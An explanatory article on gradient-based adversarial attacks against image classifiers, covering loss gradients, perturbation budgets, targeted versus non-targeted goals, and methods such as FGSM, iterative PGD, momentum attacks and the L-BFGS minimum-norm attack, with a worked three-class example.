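# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on multiclass networks, targeted and non-targeted, and their limits on multi-label networks

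## Classifiers, input gradients and the two goals of an attack

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system, usually an image, that has been altered slightly to make the system get it wrong. People often can't see the difference. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses calculus to work out how a neural network's output responds to each pixel, then shifts the pixels in whichever direction pushes the output towards an error. The goal may be to cause any mistake at all (a non-targeted attack) or a particular mistake that the attacker chose (a targeted attack).

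Researchers developed these methods mainly on networks that assign each image to exactly one class. Many other networks assign several labels to an image, which makes it less clear what counts as a mistake and whether an attacker can cause one without changing the other labels.

### One class or several labels

A neural network that classifies images converts pixel values into a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each class it can recognise. Given a photograph of a woman cycling past a parked van, a network with three classes might output logits of 2 for "person", 3 for "bicycle" and 1 for "vehicle".

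A multiclass classifier treats the classes as mutually exclusive. It passes the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ through the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes every number positive and makes them all add up to one, so that they behave like probabilities. For the photograph they are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the largest value, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$, where $F(x)$ is the softmax output for the image $x$. "Bicycle" wins. The woman and the van are plainly in the picture, but a multiclass network has no way to report them as well.

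A multi-label classifier decides about each label separately. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the usual arrangement for a neural network: a sigmoid output for each label and a threshold of 0.5. The sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}},$$

squeezes one logit into the range from 0 to 1 without looking at the others. The same three logits now give 0.88, 0.95 and 0.73. All three clear the threshold, so the network reports a person, a bicycle and a vehicle. Had none cleared it, the network would have reported nothing.

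Softmax and sigmoid outputs also respond differently when all the logits shift together. Subtracting 4 from all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels, so the prediction is still "bicycle". The sigmoid values fall to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05, all below the threshold of 0.5, so the multi-label network predicts no labels. A multiclass prediction depends only on the differences between logits, so an attacker has to make one logit overtake another. To change a label in the multi-label network, the attacker has to push that label's logit across zero, whatever the other logits are.

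Much of the experimental work uses four image collections. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of vehicles and animals, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. The version of ImageNet that most attack papers use has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. PASCAL VOC holds everyday scenes that can each contain several of 20 kinds of object, such as people, bicycles and cars, so it is well suited to testing multi-label networks.

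### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and attacking a network use nearly the same calculation. Both start from a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is bad. The standard loss for a multiclass network is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. If the true class of the photograph is "bicycle", which the network gives a probability of 0.67, the loss is $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.4.

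During training the images stay fixed and the weights $\theta$ move. The training program differentiates the loss with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the pixels. Patterson, in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of lecture slides, puts the two updates next to each other, and little changes between them except the variable. To make the true class less likely, the attacker steps uphill:

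$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x L.$$

The vector $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding number increases. An attacker can also differentiate a single logit instead of the loss. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients in training, also computes input gradients. Besides attacks, Grosse and Ba list other uses for input gradients in *Lecture 11*, including visualising what a network has learned and building images that strongly activate a chosen unit.

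For a small change $\delta$, the new loss is roughly $L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. The effects of thousands of tiny changes on the loss add up if they all have the right sign, whereas those of random changes of the same size mostly cancel. In a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ for every image. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so the approximation holds only near $x$, and many attacks recompute the gradient after each step.

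All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can differentiate through them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which also includes knowledge of the training data and hyperparameters, but an attacker can compute the gradient without either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends the assumption of white-box access, which may seem unrealistic, with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse does not hold.

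### How much an attacker may change

If the change had no limit, an attacker could replace the bicycle with a photograph of a cat, and nobody would learn anything from the network's answer. Most papers therefore measure the size of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, the difference between the altered and original images, with one of three norms.

- The $L_0$ norm counts how many entries of $\delta$ are not zero. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values have changed.
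- The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when a great many pixels change a little.
- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation norm an experiment allows. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm; *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) is one of many papers that use it. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps. The result must still be a valid image, so a value of 3 can drop only to 0.

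Budgets in different norms allow different perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) follows the RobustBench benchmark in pairing an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. Spread evenly, the $L_2$ budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. But it also allows an attacker to move a single colour value halfway across its range if the attacker leaves the others unchanged, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids.

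None of these norms measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call the framework "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. For example, someone disguising malware cares whether the program still runs, not how many bytes differ. Carlini and colleagues still use the norms because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness testable. They also expect that a network that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

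### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

Let $y$ be the true class of an image $x$ and $t$ some other class. Within the budget, $\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$, and with all pixel values still between 0 and 1, the two goals are

$$\text{non-targeted:}\quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad t \neq y.$$

Many papers write "untargeted" instead of "non-targeted". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses "error-generic" and "error-specific" for non-targeted and targeted attacks, because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or sample.

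Definitions also vary in which label the new prediction must differ from. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, uses the true class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the network's own prediction on the unaltered image. The two definitions agree whenever that prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the first definition counts the unaltered image as a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change on the other 20% of images. So two papers can report different attack success rates (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal) partly because they chose different inputs to count.

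In terms of logits, a non-targeted attack needs just one wrong class to overtake the true one:

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y > 0.$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target's logit $z_t$ exceeds every other logit. In the earlier photograph example, the logits are 3 for "bicycle", 2 for "person" and 1 for "vehicle". If a perturbation raises "person" to 3.1 and leaves the others unchanged, it succeeds both as a non-targeted attack and as a targeted attack with "person" as the target. An attack with "vehicle" as the target has made no progress, because the logit for "vehicle" is still 1 and must exceed both "bicycle" at 3 and "person" at 3.1.

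With only two classes the distinction vanishes. If the answer is not $y$, it must be the other class, and both conditions reduce to $z_t > z_y$. With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ possible targets, hence $K-1$ separate targeted problems: 9 for a CIFAR-10 image and 999 for an ImageNet image. Any solution to any one of them is also a solution to the non-targeted problem. The converse holds too, since a wrong prediction has to be some particular wrong class. If $d_t$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces class $t$, the smallest perturbation that produces any error has size

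$$d_{\text{non-targeted}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t.$$

A non-targeted attack is as hard as the easiest targeted one. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a point in a plane divided among three classes. A non-targeted attack moves the point across the nearest boundary, while a targeted attack must move it into the target class's region, however far away that is. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest, because how quickly the gap between two logits closes depends on the input gradients as well as on the gap's size.

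Morimoto and colleagues give another reason why non-targeted attacks are easier. They say the attacker only has to lower the network's confidence in the correct class, not raise its confidence in a chosen one. That is a fair description of how the attacks tend to work, but the minimum over targets is the firmer reason because it holds for any attack method.

However, it describes a perfect search, and real attacks are approximate. A non-targeted attack can move toward a class that looks close and miss a closer one. Carlini and Wagner leave non-targeted attacks out of their experiments because they regard them as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random target for each image. On ImageNet they try only 100 randomly chosen targets because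 trying all of them would take too long.

### Where the attacks came from

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past a linear classifier. Two groups, working independently, later used gradients to show that nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable too, although some researchers had hoped they would resist such attacks better.

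The earlier paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first appeared in 2013. It came from computer security, and its classifiers had two classes, legitimate and malicious, so there was only one wrong class to aim for. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, up to a fixed maximum distance from the starting point. As a demonstration, Biggio and colleagues made a linear classifier classify an MNIST "3" as a "7". They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

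Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same test, largely because the search stalled. Far from the boundary between the classes, their output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which pulled the file towards regions full of legitimate examples, the search moved again and the networks became easier to evade.

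Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing the prediction would take a visible change to the object or its background. They posed the problem in targeted form, as finding the smallest $\|r\|_2$ such that the network assigns $x + r$ to a chosen class. For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, they showed assorted photographs that the network classified as ostriches after changes too small to see.

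Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results show how much the direction of a perturbation matters compared with its size. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, they found perturbations that reduced accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a larger standard deviation, 0.1, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

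The attacker's goal also differs between the two papers. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error within a set distance of the original input, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a chosen error. Most later attacks have one of these two goals. Biggio and Roli argue for using a set distance in security testing, since a real attacker has little reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

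## How attacks within a fixed budget follow from the loss gradient

An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ wants the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. For a deep network, this problem is usually too hard to solve exactly. But if the attacker replaces the loss with its linear approximation, $L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, the solution can be derived in one line of algebra. The simplest attack uses this solution directly, and later attacks mostly try to compensate for the approximation's error.

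### The fast gradient sign method

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, where $y$ is the true class. The attacker wants to make $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$ as large as possible. An $L_\infty$ budget lets each $\delta_i$ take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$, and so

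$$\delta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

No other perturbation within the budget raises the linearised loss more. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the resulting attack as the fast gradient sign method, often shortened to FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

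Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation. After taking the step, the attacker clips any pixel value below 0 or above 1. Each pixel then has the best value it is allowed to take, so the clipped step still exactly maximises the linear approximation of the loss.

The size of $g_i$ does not appear in the formula, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.0001 moves just as far as one with a gradient of 0.1. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving an unimportant pixel less would not let an important one move further. An $L_2$ budget limits the pixels jointly, and the best step is $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which is proportional to the gradient and gives an increase of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a budget of $\epsilon$ in the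 $L_p$ norm allows an increase of $\epsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

This argument for using the sign of the gradient applies only to a single full-sized step. Most attacks that take many small steps still use the sign. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) questions this practice because taking the sign discards the magnitudes of the gradient's components.

### Why many tiny changes add up

If every entry of the gradient has size 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a sign step with a budget of 8/255 raises the linearised loss by $0.031 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072$, or about 0.96. That is enough to lower the probability of the true class from 0.67 to about 0.25. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the loss would typically move by only about 0.017, in either direction. The gap widens with the number of values $n$, because the effect of the sign step grows in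 proportion to $n$ while the typical effect of random signs grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues built an explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. In a linear model with weights $w$, a perturbed input gives the score

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta.$$

If the weights have average size $m$, the sign step makes the second term as large as $\epsilon m n$. The budget $\epsilon$ does not depend on the number of pixels $n$, so in a large enough image many invisible changes can add up to a big change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

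Part of their evidence was that the attack assumes linearity and still fools deep networks. They also moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the sign direction and tracked a deep network's logits. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which would be unexpected if adversarial examples occupied only small, isolated regions. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method is exact because the loss always rises as the score for the true class falls. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when distinguishing 3s from 7s.

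The main objection is that $w \cdot x$ can grow with the number of pixels too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, $w \cdot x$ and the change caused by the perturbation both grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies $n$ by about 51, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation of $L_2$ length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by $\sqrt{n}$, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions barely helped the attacker.

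Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. To change its answer for an image with a black right half, an attacker has to turn that half grey and then white, at which point a person would change their answer too. So a linear classifier with 10,000-dimensional inputs does not necessarily have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin think adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts until it lies very close to the data.

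Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly defend the linearity argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight $m$ as fixed, but networks normally start training with weights that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The effect of the sign step then grows like $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. It still grows relative to the original score, which hardly grows at all because, with random weights, the positive and negative parts of $w \cdot x$ largely cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the $\sqrt{n}$ growth for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more heavily. The enlarged digits are probably an exception because neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the learned weights follow the shapes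 of the digits, so the terms of $w \cdot x$ also add up instead of cancelling.

Many real networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function inside each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every region along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, so the network was not linear within the budget. The gradients in these regions differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

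I would not expect a good linear approximation to be off by that much.

The sign step can succeed even when the loss is not linear, provided the loss rises on balance along the direction it picks. An attacker can therefore use the gradient even if linearity does not explain why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the explanation, but suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, favour a geometric explanation, in which the images that a network confidently assigns to a class spread over so many dimensions that the set passes close to almost any image. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available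 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of the same class.

### How the label enters the gradient

The derivation so far works for any loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the gradient has a simple form that also explains how to aim an attack. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $z_i$ gives $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the softmax probability $p_i$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the true class and nothing for the others. Hence

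$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = y]$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. In words, the gradient at the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with a 1 in the true class's place and 0 everywhere else.

The network gives the photograph of the cyclist probabilities of 0.24 for "person", 0.67 for "bicycle", which is the true class, and 0.09 for "vehicle". The loss gradient for these classes is 0.24, −0.33 and 0.09. Its entries always add up to zero. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the score for "bicycle" and raises the other two, "person" more than "vehicle" because the network gives it a higher probability.

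The chain rule carries this back to the pixels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the result, which rearranges to

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

Each wrong class contributes a term to the gradient that points in the direction that closes the gap between that class and the true class, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. A non-targeted attack therefore tends to move the image towards the most probable wrong class. A weakness of the formula is that if the network is almost certain of the true class, every $p_i$ in the sum is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes.

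For a targeted attack, the attacker wants the probability of the target $t$ to rise, so the loss computed with $t$ as the label has to fall. The step becomes

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)).$$

Here $t$ replaces $y$, and a minus sign replaces the plus. Both changes are necessary, because stepping uphill with the target label drives the image away from the target, and stepping downhill with the true label makes the network more confident in the right answer. With "vehicle" as the target, the downhill direction at the logits is −0.24 for "person", −0.67 for "bicycle" and +0.91 for "vehicle". This direction mostly raises the target's logit and lowers the logit of whichever class currently ranks highest.

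With only two classes, both formulas give a positive multiple of $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$. Their signs agree at every pixel, so the two attacks take the same step.

### A worked example with three classes

A classifier with two input numbers and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let its logits be

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2, \qquad z_3 = -x_1 - x_2.$$

At the point $x = (2, 1)$ the logits are 2, 1 and −3, and the softmax probabilities are about 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005. The classifier correctly predicts class 1. This example does not require inputs to lie between 0 and 1.

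For the non-targeted attack, subtracting the one-hot label from the probabilities gives −0.272, 0.268 and 0.005. The input gradients of the three logits are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Weighting each by its entry and adding them up gives

$$\nabla_x L(x, 1) \approx (-0.277,\ 0.263).$$

The signs are $(-1, +1)$, so the step lands on $(2 - \epsilon,\ 1 + \epsilon)$, where the logits are $2 - \epsilon$, $1 + \epsilon$ and −3. The classifier predicts class 2 once $1 + \epsilon > 2 - \epsilon$, which means $\epsilon > 0.5$. The changes to the two inputs cancel in the logit of class 3, which stays at −3. A larger budget only increases the classifier's confidence in class 2.

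The attacker now targets class 3. The gradient of the loss with label 3 is approximately $(1.723,\ 1.263)$. Both components are positive, so the step that lowers the loss subtracts $\epsilon$ from each coordinate. The new point is $(2 - \epsilon,\ 1 - \epsilon)$, with logits $2 - \epsilon$, $1 - \epsilon$ and $-3 + 2\epsilon$. Class 3's logit passes class 2's at $\epsilon = 4/3$, but it becomes the largest only when $-3 + 2\epsilon > 2 - \epsilon$, or $\epsilon > 5/3$.

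| Budget $\epsilon$ | Logits after the non-targeted step | Prediction | Logits after the step towards class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6, 1.4, −3 | 1 | 1.6, 0.6, −2.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.4, 1.6, −3 | 2 | 1.4, 0.4, −1.8 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 2.5, −3 | 2 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 0.3, 2.7, −3 | 2 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.4 | 3 |

No attack can succeed with a smaller budget. The gap between classes 1 and 2 starts at 1, and a budget of $\epsilon$ can close it by at most $2\epsilon$, since each input contributes at most $\epsilon$. The gap between classes 1 and 3 starts at 5 and can close by at most $3\epsilon$. The attack targeting class 3 therefore needs more than three times the budget of the non-targeted attack, and it has to lower $x_2$, which the non-targeted attack raises. An attack targeting class 2 would take the same step as the non-targeted one.

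### Taking many small steps

The three-class example suits a single step because its logits are linear. In a deep network, a full-sized step relies on a gradient that is out of date before it lands. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, deal with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

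$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\right\}.$$

The clipping function moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and keeps every pixel within the valid range. On the scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. A budget of 16 therefore gets 20 steps, and a budget of 8 gets 10, enough for a pixel to reach the edge even if one step moves it back.

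In a multi-step attack, a pixel can change direction when the gradient does, and it doesn't have to finish at the edge of the budget. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared the perturbations from single-step and multi-step attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.13. If the loss were linear within the budget, the perturbations would have pointed in the same direction.

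Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a targeted version, for a reason that has little to do with optimisation. ImageNet has many closely related classes, and a non-targeted attack may only get the network to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more interesting errors, they aim at the class that the network considers least likely for the original image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_i p_i(x), \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_k - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y_{LL}))\right\}.$$

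The network might then label an image of a dog as an aeroplane. In the three-class example, the least likely class is class 3, which needs a budget of 5/3. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also describes a one-step version and the option of choosing the target at random.

### Projection and random starts

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so it always climbs the same hill. A loss surface with many hills may have a higher one elsewhere within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a standard problem of constrained optimisation, maximising $L(x + \delta, y)$ over all allowed $\delta$, and solve it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name, the non-targeted version climbs. It runs as follows:

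1. Pick a random starting point $x_0$ within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Start again from another random point if time permits, and keep the best result.

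For an $L_\infty$ budget, projection is the same as Kurakin and colleagues' clipping, so the two methods differ in the random start. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and projection shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ back to length $\epsilon$. A targeted version computes the loss with the target's label and steps to reduce it.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives an example in which a bad starting point makes an attack fail even though all the logits are linear. The classifier has one input number and three classes, and only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true class within the budget. The attack maximises a margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true one, so each step follows the gradient for whichever wrong class is currently ahead. From half of the possible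 starting points, that is the class that can't overtake the true one, and the attack fails. A single random start therefore succeeds with probability 50%, and at least one of two succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. An attack that targets the reachable class directly would succeed from any starting point.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on real networks from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions from one another, but their losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. As they acknowledge, the runs can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum. Similar losses also don't guarantee that every end point is misclassified. They also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against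 the gradient at the original image, which a single gradient step from that image could never produce.

Random starts can also help single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found networks whose loss curves sharply right next to the training images, so the gradient there poorly predicts the loss farther away. Taking a small random step out of that region before the gradient step made the attack stronger at the same total budget, even on ordinary networks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason random starts help when such attacks are used as training data. They reduce the expected size of the final perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

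Croce and Hein consider PGD's fixed step size one of its weaknesses. A sign step moves every pixel by the full $\alpha$ however small its gradient has become, so the image can oscillate around a peak in the loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls, restarting each time from the best point so far. Both versions still struggle when the gradient is uninformative. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) describes networks on which PGD often fails because the gradients are small and keep changing direction, although adversarial examples still exist.

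### Momentum

An iterative attack decides each step from the latest gradient alone. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that this makes it greedy. It settles into poor local maxima that depend on quirks of the network under attack, and they say it "overfits", whereas a single step "underfits". Their remedy is a running total of past gradients. Starting from $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x$, each iteration computes

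$$g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ controls how much earlier gradients contribute to each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to the basic iterative one, and at $\mu = 1$ every earlier gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale of the gradient varies a lot between iterations, so they divide each gradient by its $L_1$ norm to keep any one from dominating. They set $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ for $T$ iterations, which keeps every pixel within the $L_\infty$ budget without clipping.

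Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient alternates between +3 and −2, in units of one ten-thousandth. The basic iterative method uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it started. If the method instead accumulates the gradients with $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2. These stay positive because the positive gradients are larger than the negative ones, so the pixel moves up at all four steps.

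The targeted version accumulates the gradient of $L(x_k, t)$ and subtracts the step. Dong and colleagues added momentum largely to help adversarial examples fool networks other than the one that produced them, and their method has become a standard starting point for such attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use it as the default base for most of the attacks in their benchmark. They run non-targeted attacks for 10 iterations and targeted attacks for 300, both with a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 1.6/255. Over 300 iterations a pixel could change by 30 times its budget, so the targeted attacks need clipping, which Dong and colleagues' own step size makes unnecessary.

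## How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether each image can be attacked successfully within that budget. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that reaches its goal, which gives a distance for each image. From these distances, we can calculate the network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, at different budgets without running the attack again. For example, if the distances for four correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against the budget and find pairs of networks whose curves cross, so which network looks more robust depends on the budget.

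The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If the search misses a smaller one, the network looks more robust than it is.

Finding the smallest perturbation is harder than finding one within a fixed budget, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. An attacker can enforce a budget by projection, but has no comparably simple way to move an image to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

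### A penalty in place of a constraint

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the problem for a target class $t$ as

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Standard optimisers can handle the last condition, a box constraint on the $n$ pixel values. The condition on the class is the awkward one, because it either holds or fails and so has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

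$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + L(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The loss $L(x+r, t)$ falls as the network becomes more confident in the target, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty on distortion. The attack fails if $c$ is too high, because the optimiser barely changes the image, while a value that is too low lets the image reach the target class with more distortion than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem for several values of $c$ using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The method is usually called the L-BFGS attack.

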